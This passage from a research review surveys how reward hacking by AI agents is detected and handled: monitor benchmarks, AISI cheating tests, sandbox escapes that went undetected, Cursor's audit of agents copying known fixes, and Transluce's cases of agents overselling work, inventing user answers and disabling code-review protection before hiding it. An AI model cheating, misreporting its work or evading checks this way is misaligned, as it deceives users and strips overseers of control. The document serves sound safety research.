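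Such a monitor is still useful for choosing which runs people should review. If each review takes ten minutes, checking all 10,000 runs would take about 1,670 hours, while checking only the 654 flagged runs would take 109 hours and still find most of the hacks. But the monitor would be a poor basis for automatic punishment, since three in four of the runs it flagged would contain no hacking.

### Long runs are harder to judge

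Published results for monitors are hard to compare because each dataset has its own format and definition of a hack. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) converted eleven public datasets to a common format and tested six inexpensive language models on 5,021 responses from six of those datasets. Each model, with no special training, read a task and a response and estimated the probability that the response was a hack.

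Two of the six datasets, MALT and TRACE, contain records of agents using tools over many turns. They resemble a deployed agent's work more closely than the other four, which are mainly shorter exchanges. The table leaves out Grok 4.1 Fast, which its provider withdrew before the team finished testing it.

| Monitor | AUC | False positive rate | Accuracy on MALT and TRACE | Accuracy on the other four |
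|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The four strongest monitors were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the tool-using runs than on the shorter exchanges, and the share of hacks they caught fell by 25 to 28 points. An overall AUC of 0.96 does not reflect this drop because the shorter exchanges make up four-fifths of the test. Quan and colleagues warn that the two groups of datasets also differ in the kinds of hacks they contain and how people labelled them, so length and tool use may not fully explain the drop. Their test also excluded records of more than 32,000 tokens, and real agents often produce longer ones. Kezendirane cites a finding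 by Martin and Roger that leading monitors miss subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

Even the lowest false positive rate in the table would produce many false alarms if hacks were rare. At 2.2%, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite would wrongly flag about 216 of the 9,800 legitimate runs in the earlier example. Even if it caught all 200 hacks, fewer than half of the runs it flagged would be hacks.

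The agent's reasoning did not help every monitor. Removing it from the transcripts lowered the AUC of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950 on a sample of 800 responses and made no difference to GPT-5 Nano. On a separate comparison set, removing it raised the AUC of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.779 to 0.849. Perhaps the agent's justifications misled the small model, or the extra text made its task harder. All three monitors did poorly when given only the reasoning, with AUCs between 0.59 and 0.66. At least on these datasets, a monitor would therefore lose far more AUC by reading only the reasoning than by reading only the actions.

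When transcripts are long, developers may also be tempted to have a model pick out suspicious passages and then judge only those. This worked nearly as well as reading everything when Qwen 3.5 Flash did both jobs (AUC 0.958). When the weaker GPT-5 Nano picked the passages and Qwen judged them, the AUC dropped to 0.879.

Training a monitor on examples of hacks gave excellent results on new responses from the training datasets but mixed results on other datasets. After training on open-ended responses, Qwen3.5-4B reached an AUC of 0.997 on new responses from the same datasets. Quan and colleagues repeated the training six times, each time holding out a different dataset for testing. The average AUC rose only from 0.859 to 0.895, and on one dataset it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. The trained model also made some of its mistakes with much greater confidence. A near-perfect result on a developer's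 own data is therefore weak evidence that the monitor will work on another company's agents.

### Comparing several runs at once

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a dataset of 517 records of coding sessions, 268 of which contain hacks. Claude Opus 4.5 invented the sessions, with instructions to make the hacks subtle, and three software engineers reviewed them. Monitors read the records one at a time or in groups of up to ten that mixed hacked and legitimate sessions.

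GPT-5.2, the best monitor, scored 45% on single records and 63% in groups. The paper calls this score a "Detection Rate", but it is not the share of hacks caught. It is a macro F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy. For each class, hack and legitimate, F1 is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of the monitor's verdicts for that class that are right, and recall is the share of the class that it finds. Macro F1 is the average over the two classes. A monitor that never flagged anything would find every legitimate run and no hacks, and would still score about 33% on this dataset. GPT-5.2's 45% on single records is not far above that.

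Part of the low score may come from the prompt. In *RH-Detect*, Qwen 3.5 Flash judged the same 517 records one at a time with different instructions. Its accuracy on MALT and TRACE together implies that it judged at least 64% of the TRACE records correctly, which corresponds to a macro F1 of at least 57%. Qwen 3.5 Flash is a much cheaper model, so how the question was worded and how the answer was read probably account for some of the difference.

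Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most from comparing records. When it judged them one at a time, every hack it flagged was real, but it missed most hacks. Its score rose by 34 points when it judged records in groups of ten, perhaps because an odd shortcut is easier to recognise next to runs that did the job properly. Each record has its own scenario, so the groups mixed different tasks, and a company might be able to batch unrelated runs in the same way. Monitors were also better at identifying the kind of hack when more of the group was legitimate, which is encouraging because legitimate runs usually outnumber hacks in practice.

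Deshpande and colleagues read a sample of the monitors' explanations to see why the monitors missed hacks. In some sessions, the user accepted the result without noticing the hack, and the monitor treated that acceptance as proof that nothing was wrong. In others, the agent openly described the hack, and the monitor treated the openness as a sign of good faith. Monitors also dismissed hard-coded or empty solutions as poor engineering. They were much better at identifying altered tests than at identifying misused tools or leaked information, which required them to understand the task's purpose.

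### Telling a hack from an honest failure

In *Terminal Wrench*, the monitor had to distinguish hacks from successful honest work. Honest work that fails but still gets a good score is harder to tell from a hack. Kezendirane built a test for this in which an agent matches orders with delivery records. The agent can see its score, which is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can raise the score dishonestly by removing unfinished orders from the list or marking them complete without doing the work.

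In three scripted runs, the agent scored 100% with only half of the six orders right. In the first, it tried all six and made mistakes in three. In the second, it did three and marked the rest complete. In the third, it did three and removed the others from the list. A monitor that used only the gap between score and progress could not tell the runs apart. To label such runs, a program replays the agent's actions, undoes any manipulation and recalculates the score. The score stays at 100% for the run with honest mistakes and drops to 50% for the two hacks.

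Kezendirane then collected 60 runs by a small Llama agent, including 14 hacking attempts and 35 honest failures. Monitors read the runs under two sets of instructions. One defined manipulation as the two dishonest actions, and the other as anything that raises the score without real progress. The AUC measures how well the monitors separated the hacking attempts from honest failures whose score was too high.

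| Monitor | Definition of manipulation | Hacking attempts flagged (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two named actions | 13 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Effect on the score | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Two named actions | 6 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Effect on the score | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Two fixed rules | Two named actions | 14 | 1 | 0.98 |

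The small monitor missed most hacks under one set of instructions and flagged most honest agents under the other. Gemini did better under both, but its AUC of 0.80 is imprecise because the test had only 14 hacks (95% interval 0.66 to 0.93). The fixed rules did best, partly because they check for the same two actions that define a hack in this test.

The rules could not detect a hack that nobody had thought of. In 25 further scripted runs, the agent finished two of its four orders, for a score of 50%. It then added two orders from outside the task to its list and completed them, which raised the score to four out of six, or 67%. Gemini flagged none of these runs, even with the definition based on the effect on the score. Its explanations usually described the extra orders correctly but treated the run as an unfinished task. The small Llama monitor flagged all 25 runs and, when it read the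 plain action log, none of 25 similar honest failures. But every one of its explanations wrongly claimed that the agent had removed orders from the list.

A person checking those alarms would find the accusation false and might then dismiss a real hack. Kezendirane suggests using rules to catch known hacks and a language model for the rest, and testing that model on unfamiliar hacks instead of assuming it will recognise them. The study covers one artificial task and one invented hack of this kind, so it shows that a capable monitor can have this weakness but not how common it is.

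### Stress-testing the score

Developers can also look for hacking without reading the agent's record. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) propose changing the superficial features of a task or an answer, keeping its substance, and checking whether the score changes. If it changes a lot, the score depended on the superficial features.

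Suppose a judge gives an essay 8.5 out of 10. It gives 6.0 to a version with the same argument but without the headings and confident phrases, and 8.3 to a version that keeps the style but drops the main argument. The judge is mostly scoring style, and a system trained on its scores would learn to produce that style. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* recommends testing judges with the second kind of change, which removes the argument and keeps the style.

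For code, the surface might be the numbers in the visible tests. If those numbers change, a program that sorts lists will still pass, but a lookup table of the original answers will fail. The method works even if the agent wrote down no reasoning. However, it assumes that the change preserved the substance. A rewritten essay may be less clear, and new test inputs may be harder than the old ones, so people need to check a sample of the changes. The method would also miss an agent that reads the expected answers from the grader's files each time, since that agent would pass the altered tests too.

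### What a monitor found in government tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has used a monitor on a larger scale. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers cybersecurity tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. The rules say which systems the model may attack and how. AISI counts a step outside those rules as cheating if the model takes it as a shortcut to the goal. Nobody prompted the models to cheat.

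A language model read the full record of every run, including reasoning and actions, and marked any cheating. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases of cheating that people had found by hand. All five models tried to cheat, and the more capable models did not cheat more often. Constantin reports rates, over 475 runs per model, of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If the runs were independent, each figure has a margin of error of two to three percentage points, so the difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview is real, but the order of the OpenAI models is not reliable. AISI calls the figures lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

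Common reward hacks included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the test and probing the testing software for the answer. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept looking for another way and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's infrastructure. This set off an ordinary security alert, which does not depend on a language model's judgement.

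AISI also checked two simpler ways of finding cheats, one of which was to ask the model afterwards whether it had done anything prohibited or suspicious. Models did not reliably mention their cheating, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. Some described it as allowed, which may have been an honest misunderstanding. METR got clearer answers from o3, but it had asked about a specific plan, while the models AISI tested had to identify the problem themselves.

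The other was to look for cheating in the chain of thought, but models often did not discuss it there. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much to reason before each action, and it rarely wrote any reasoning for the actions that counted as cheating. AISI could not examine this for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it lacked full access to their reasoning. In other runs, the model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Reasoning that mentions a hack is useful to a monitor, but the absence of such reasoning is little evidence that the model did not cheat.

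AISI's staff also review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and they know of no successful cheat that was missed. There could still have been cheating that neither the monitor nor the reviewers recognised.

### Monitoring is getting harder

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. This is good for monitorability because it makes it harder for models to keep something out of their reasoning.

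The outlook had worsened by November, when Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) wrote that they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* found that better pretraining and some design changes made models better at solving problems without written reasoning. RL and training on text written by other models could make them better at controlling the reasoning they do write. The team regards both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability.

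AISI reached a similar conclusion from testing models before their release. It found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than it had expected. The findings appear in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) and the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

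*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (ifeng Tech), reports that, without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out of their reasoning whatever the researchers told them to omit, though they had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. These tests measured what models can do when asked, and AISI has no figures for how often they omit things from their reasoning unprompted.

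If reasoning becomes less informative, monitors will have to rely more on actions, and the results in *Terminal Wrench* suggest that this could weaken detection. AISI tested a monitor that saw only actions by having models try to break out of simulated sandboxes, the closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI used a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. It still refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs.

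The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. A stronger sandbox may therefore also make escapes easier to detect, because an agent has to do more to get out.

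## What does watching real work reveal about measured and intended quality?

Audits of benchmark runs and records of ordinary use both show how an agent reached its result. Benchmark tasks have known answers, so an auditor can compare the score with how the agent earned it, but nobody was relying on the work. Records of ordinary use show what happened to people who relied on the agent's work, though they seldom include a correct answer to check it against. The rate of reward hacking found in one kind of record is a poor guide to the rate in the other.

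### Fixes that the agent looked up

SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, uses bugs that real projects fixed long ago. The fix is often on the public web, and sometimes in the repository's history, so an agent may be able to find it without working it out.

Cursor published an audit of this behaviour in June 2026. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an auditor model that read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its "Max" effort setting. The auditor saw the problem and the full record of each run, but not whether the run had passed. It judged that the agent had retrieved a known fix in 63% of the successful runs. In 57% of all runs, the agent found the fix on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the repository's history for the later change that repaired the bug.

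An agent can sometimes infer that a bug has already been fixed. One task from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, used a 2019 bug in the program jq. The agent tried to reproduce the bug but couldn't, because the copy of jq on its machine was newer than the fix. It concluded that somebody had already solved the problem, which pushed it towards searching for the solution.

Cursor then repeated the benchmarks with the repository's history removed and the internet blocked, except for sites that supply software packages. The pass rates, in per cent, changed as follows:

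| Model | Pro, open access | Pro, restricted | Multilingual, open access | Multilingual, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1 | 73.0 | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7 | 54.0 | 79.2 | 71.6 |
| Opus 4.6 Max | – | less than 1 point lower | 76.3 | 76.1 |

Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell by only 14 points, from 87.1 to 73, when its access was restricted, even though it had copied 63% of its successful fixes. Those copied fixes accounted for about 55 of the original points, and problems it solved itself accounted for the other 32. If it still solved all of those 32 points' worth of problems with restricted access, it also solved about three-quarters of the problems whose fixes it had previously copied. The 14-point drop is therefore a better estimate of how much copying inflated its score than the 63%, which measures how often it copied.

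Even that estimate is rough. The drop could be too large, because blocking the web also removes documentation that an honest programmer would use. It could also be too small if the model remembers some fixes from its training data.

The inflation distorts comparisons between models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points with open access but by only 6.0 with restricted access, so about 60% of the apparent progress disappeared. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from ninth to last among the 18 model settings. The GPT models lost 1.1 to 3.8 points.

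Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells Composer, which competes with the other models, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. But Composer had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, which makes it harder to dismiss the audit as marketing. Jain also notes that Cursor's copies of the tasks predated a SWE-bench update that removes future history, and that agents tried to hack more often when told to keep working without stopping. In October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) introduced a revised benchmark that its full title describes as harder to game.

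Other evaluators have found the same problem. NIST reports that Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Blocking Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, lowered the models' performance by about 15%.

Restricting access is not always possible. BrowseComp tests how well an agent can find information on the web, so the agent needs web access to do the test honestly. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had twice used that access to search successfully for the test's answer key. The two searches barely change its score.

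An auditor also has to distinguish a hack from a fault in the benchmark. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that downloaded the original version of the test file it was supposed to write, which counts as a hack. In another case, working code failed the grading rubric because the task description and the check did not match, and the audit recorded this as a fault in the benchmark.

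### Three estimates for one model

After an evaluator finds cheating, it still has to decide how to score those runs. METR (2026) faced this problem when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated in some runs by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods. In one task, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

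| How METR treated the runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Counting the runs as failures assumes that Sol could not have solved those tasks without the exploit, and counting them as successes assumes that it could have. Cursor's results for Opus 4.8 suggest that a model could often have solved some of the tasks but not all of them. Leaving the runs out avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

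METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of Sol's capabilities. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and benchmark scores OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

### When the agent says it has finished

People who delegate work to an agent often see only its final message. That message serves as the evaluation signal, because they use it to decide whether to accept the work or check it further.

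Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared what agents on two benchmarks said they had done with what they had actually done. The benchmarks use simulated tasks, not records of ordinary use, but a program can check the outcome. On tau2-bench, agents handle customer-service requests by changing records in a database. An agent might tell a customer that it has issued a refund when the database contains no refund, which Advani calls false success.

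Agents failed in 1,730 of 9,876 tau2-bench runs and claimed success in 616 of those runs (36% of failures and about 6% of all runs). The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had. Advani identified the false claims by searching the closing messages for certain phrases. These labels matched a manual review of 200 failures 91.5% of the time.

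False success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and about 48% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks. The simulated customer in the telecom tasks could check the result independently, which may have discouraged false claims. However, only this set of tasks allowed such checks, and it also differed from the others in other ways.

The second benchmark, AppWorld, gives coding agents tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping. Agents can record either success or failure when they finish. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agent recorded success. This figure excludes 3,120 runs without a status and two agent designs that always reported success. The agents also used old models such as GPT-4o, so the figure is not a good estimate for current agents.

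A second model reading the conversation was a poor safeguard. The best AI judge on tau2-bench separated false successes from real ones with an AUC of 0.64 without the agent's closing message and 0.58 with it. Judges tended to treat confident wording as evidence that the agent had completed the task. A simple classifier trained on word patterns reached 0.83 on new tasks, but only about 0.69 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Checking the database directly would avoid this reliance on wording.

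Agents can also overstate how carefully they worked. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of the incomplete runs ended with a misleading report. Some of these reports claimed a complete review, and others did not mention the unread files.

### Overselling and weakened review in real sessions

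In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce looked for similar behaviour in 8,600 real coding sessions. Its study, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used sessions from Transluce's own work and from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers chose to share.

One of the two behaviours Transluce looked for was overselling. An agent oversells its work if its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the record supports, even though the agent had access to the accurate information, for instance in a tool's output. An agent that says the tests pass without having run them is overselling, even if it corrects itself later.

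The other behaviour, which Transluce calls monitor evasion, is weakening a check on the agent's own work without the user's permission. Examples include skipping a required review, loosening a test and switching off the automatic checks that run when a programmer saves a change to the repository. Such actions count as monitor evasion even if the agent tells the user about them, but fixing a test that is wrong does not.

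A case was severe if it had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code to a live product, or if the behaviour was flagrant. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives these rates:

| Sessions | Overselling | Severe overselling | Monitor evasion | Severe monitor evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 34.7% | 1.8% | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Transluce's own | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

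In one severe case of overselling, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a planned feature and record the decisions. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned an empty reply sixteen times. Each time, the agent invented an answer, and it wrote these answers into a file that other agents would treat as final. When it presented the user with a summary of the decisions, the user asked where the answers had come from.

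In a severe case of monitor evasion, an agent bypassed a repository's rule that a person must approve each change before it joins the main version. The agent told the user it was merging the change, removed the approval requirement and merged the unreviewed code, which automatically sent the code to a running system. It then restored the requirement, so anyone who checked the repository's settings afterwards would have found the protection in place.

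Most cases were much less serious. One agent listed a new menu link as "verified working" although it could not see the page, which was behind a login. The claim was probably true, because the agent had written the link into the code and the update had gone through.

Claude Opus 5 labelled the sessions using a detailed rubric for each behaviour. To refine the rubrics, the researchers ran them on 100 random sessions, reviewed the cases Claude had labelled severe and compared its labels with a small set of human labels. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against each severe label and reviewed the disagreements themselves. Most of these checks covered severe cases, so the 34.7% is less certain than the figures near 2%.

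Those figures apply only to SWE-chat. Across both sets of sessions, the rate of severe cases was about 1.1% for each behaviour. One user accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had explicit rules about code review. Without those cases, the severe evasion rate in SWE-chat would fall from 1.9% to about 1.1%. But many sessions had no review process to evade, so the rate would be higher among sessions where evasion was possible.

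The results also don't describe agents in general. Claude Opus 4.6 produced more than three-quarters of the SWE-chat sessions, and developers gave different models different tasks, so Transluce warns against comparing models. But the agents were doing real work, which removes most of the uncertainty about whether they thought they were being tested.

These behaviours overlap only partly with reward hacking. An agent that loosens a failing test has clearly raised a score without doing the work, but one that skips a slow check may just be saving time. In the severe cases, agents often reasoned that disabling a check was "pragmatic", especially when they considered the change minor. They also often said that the failing tests were unrelated to their work, but rarely checked. Written project rules did not reliably prevent these behaviours.

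### What users notice

Transluce's judge could find problems that the user had missed. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, counted only problems that developers complained about or corrected. They studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Of those sessions, 5,785 came from SWE-chat, so the study shares some of its data with Transluce's.

GPT-5.4 extracted 16,118 episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer asked for or wanted. Two experts reviewed 200 of them and judged 93% to be real. The agent broke an explicit instruction in 38% of episodes and misreported its own work in 23%. About 90% of all episodes made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust in the agent, but did not damage the software. When a session showed how a problem was resolved, the developer usually had to point it out first.

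The 23% is a share of complaints, not of sessions. That is roughly 3,600 episodes, so at most about 18% of sessions contained a complaint about false reporting. Transluce's judge found overselling in 34.7% of SWE-chat sessions. The samples and definitions differ, but misleading reports that nobody challenged probably account for part of the gap.

The number of problems per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share of those problems that involved false reporting grew. Because the total fell, the larger share does not necessarily mean that false reporting became more common. Developers also moved towards command-line agents, where false reporting makes up a larger share of complaints. The growth in its share was not statistically significant within either command-line or code-editor sessions alone.

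Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code and apparent completion more than honest reporting, because honesty is harder to measure. This explanation would fit the shift in complaints, but it can't be tested with the session logs.

Public complaints are weaker evidence. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving, drawn from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. An AI classifier labelled the reports, and the collection carries the caveat "Reports, not verified events."

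Despite the project's name, the classifier tagged only 217 reports (6.0%) as reward hacking. It tagged 87 for faked metrics and 45 for altered tests. Even if no report had more than one of these three tags, together they would cover less than 10% of reports. The most common tag was overeagerness, at 43.4%. The classifier rated 121 reports as severe across all kinds of misbehaviour.

None of these numbers measures how often agents hack. People rarely post about sessions that went well, and nobody knows how many sessions the reports are drawn from. A hack that fooled the user would not be reported. The collection is more useful for finding kinds of failure that a test should cover.

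### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins to a reward for the chatbot's "Nerdy" personality. This problem was milder, but the company documented it from the first complaints to the cause. No drop in test scores or jump in training measurements signaled it. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked OpenAI to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%.

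The numbers did not seem alarming at the time. When mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, OpenAI looked at where they occurred and found them concentrated in Nerdy responses, which on average had about 80 times as many as other responses. A trend picked up from the internet would probably have spread more evenly.

This pointed to the Nerdy personality but didn't establish the cause, because the personality's instructions asked for playful language, which could have explained some of the mentions of goblins without any fault in training. So OpenAI used Codex to compare answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words, which revealed the bias in the Nerdy reward.

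OpenAI says the habit spread beyond Nerdy partly because model outputs were reused as training examples. A search of the examples used for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also showed that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal habits, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

In March 2026, OpenAI retired Nerdy, an optional personality used in one response in forty. It also removed the reward for that style and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It never had a Nerdy option, but the reward still affected it, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the words.

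### What a single score leaves out

A benchmark score shows how many results passed a check, but not whether the agent looked up the answer or worked it out, whether its report was true, or whether it weakened a safeguard. The score also omits qualities that the check didn't cover. NIST points out that when evaluators ignore these differences, their comparisons penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions.

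Code that passes a benchmark's tests without cheating may still not be good enough to use. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), experienced open-source maintainers reviewed code changes written by AI agents. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 contributions. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. If the same share applied to an agent that scored 60%, only about 30% of its solutions would be acceptable as first submitted.

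That does not measure cheating, and it may underestimate what the agents could do. They dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests can also be too strict, because those taken from real projects often check for one particular change and can reject a different but correct solution. Scores on the same benchmark may therefore be too high for one agent and too low for another.

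Developers can use some evidence from real use to test a model before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI replays real conversations with a new model and uses its responses to predict how often it will misbehave. For behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the new rate better than the previous model's rate did in 8 of 11 cases, and better than a set of challenging prompts did in all 4 cases. The model suspected it was being tested about as rarely in the replayed conversations as in real use, but more often in traditional evaluations. However, the method can predict only behaviours that someone has decided to count. OpenAI, for example, started counting mentions of goblins only after users had complained.

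## What happens after a hack is caught?

After OpenAI traced ChatGPT's goblins to the Nerdy reward, it removed the reward. Developers who catch an agent cheating can also block the route it used, penalise the behaviour in training, or reject the work and carry on. Another option is to tell the model during training that the hack is allowed, in the hope that cheating on tests does not lead to worse behaviour.

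### Blocking the route

Alibaba's Qwen team used RL to train Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open coding model, on bugs from real projects. As on SWE-bench Pro, an agent could earn the reward by finding the project's original fix. The team took the usual precaution of cutting each repository's links to its online copy. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), as agents became more capable, some restored those links and others downloaded the project's history with general-purpose network tools.

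Switching off the internet would have stopped this, but the agents needed it to install packages and read documentation. The team instead blocked any command that combined a repository's address with a word associated with downloading, and told the agent what was prohibited. With the blocker, the average run grew from 50 turns to 130, which the team interprets as a new ability to work on long tasks. Agents without it learned to retrieve the answers. After inspecting runs by hand, the team reports that the blocker effectively eliminated the hacking. However, it gives no rate, and a rule based on particular words can miss a download phrased differently.

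Blocking only part of a hack can leave agents enough information to keep exploiting it. *AuraForge* (2026), a system that builds security tasks for training coding agents, first hid only the saved changes that contained the answer. Agents exploited the rest of the history, which was still useful because programmers usually write a feature over many changes. *AuraForge* then deleted the whole history.

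Blocking an exploit throughout training may prevent a model from becoming good at it. *SWE-Master* (2026) trained another coding agent with the retrieval of fixes blocked at every stage. The agent's score fell slightly in a test without the block. The paper's explanation is that the agent was bad at the exploit because it had never practised it. A more capable model might be able to use the exploit without practice.

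Blocking the route used for a hack has few drawbacks when honest agents don't need it, as in Thaman's hardened environment. It is harder when agents use the same tool for both honest work and cheating, as Qwen's agents did with internet access.

### Keeping the check up to date

In June 2026 the Qwen team argued in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed reward keeps working as the agent it trains improves. After developers close the known gaps in a reward, a stronger agent finds others.

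After the team closed the known leaks, runs in which the model Qwen-Turbo tampered with the testing software passed 41% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs. But the 4% of runs in which it retrieved a copy of the solution passed 72% of the time. Closing the leaks therefore seems to have stopped tampering from helping the agent pass, while retrieval still helped. The comparison does not prove this, since agents may tamper mostly on tasks they are already failing.

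The team then added a monitor that read the full record of each run and lowered the reward for suspicious ways of getting information. After each stage of training, an AI reviewer examined runs that had passed or triggered the monitor, and the team added recurring new shortcuts to the monitor's list. These are the average results on three versions of SWE-bench:

| Share of runs | Trained without the monitor | Trained with it |
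|---|---|---|
| Passed without triggering the monitor | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed and triggered the monitor | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell by almost 8 points, while the rate of clean passes rose by 20 points. A developer who watched only the total would have concluded that the monitor had made the model worse.

The same monitor trained the model and counted its hacks, so a shortcut the monitor missed would appear in the table as a clean pass. Repeating the benchmark with restricted access, as Cursor did in its audit, would give a more independent figure.

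Developers can also replace a check with one that better measures what they want. To score web pages, the Qwen team first used judges that read the code and looked at screenshots. Models learned to raise these scores by writing longer and longer code. Another judge scored recordings of a program using the page, clicking its buttons and filling in its forms. Training on that judge's scores produced better pages, and their length stayed stable.

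### How much a monitor has to catch

A penalty discourages hacking only if it makes hacking earn less reward on average than honest work. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses training in which an agent gains reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If violations still earn more on average, training favours them. The agent can then come to treat safety rules as obstacles to get around, when it should treat them as evidence of what people want.

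An invented case shows how good the monitor has to be. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability p, earning 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A hack always passes the tests. It earns 1 if the monitor misses it and costs 1 if the monitor detects it, which happens with probability d. The average reward for hacking is

(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−1) = 1 − 2d,

while honest work earns p on average. Hacking therefore pays unless

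d > (1 − p) / 2.

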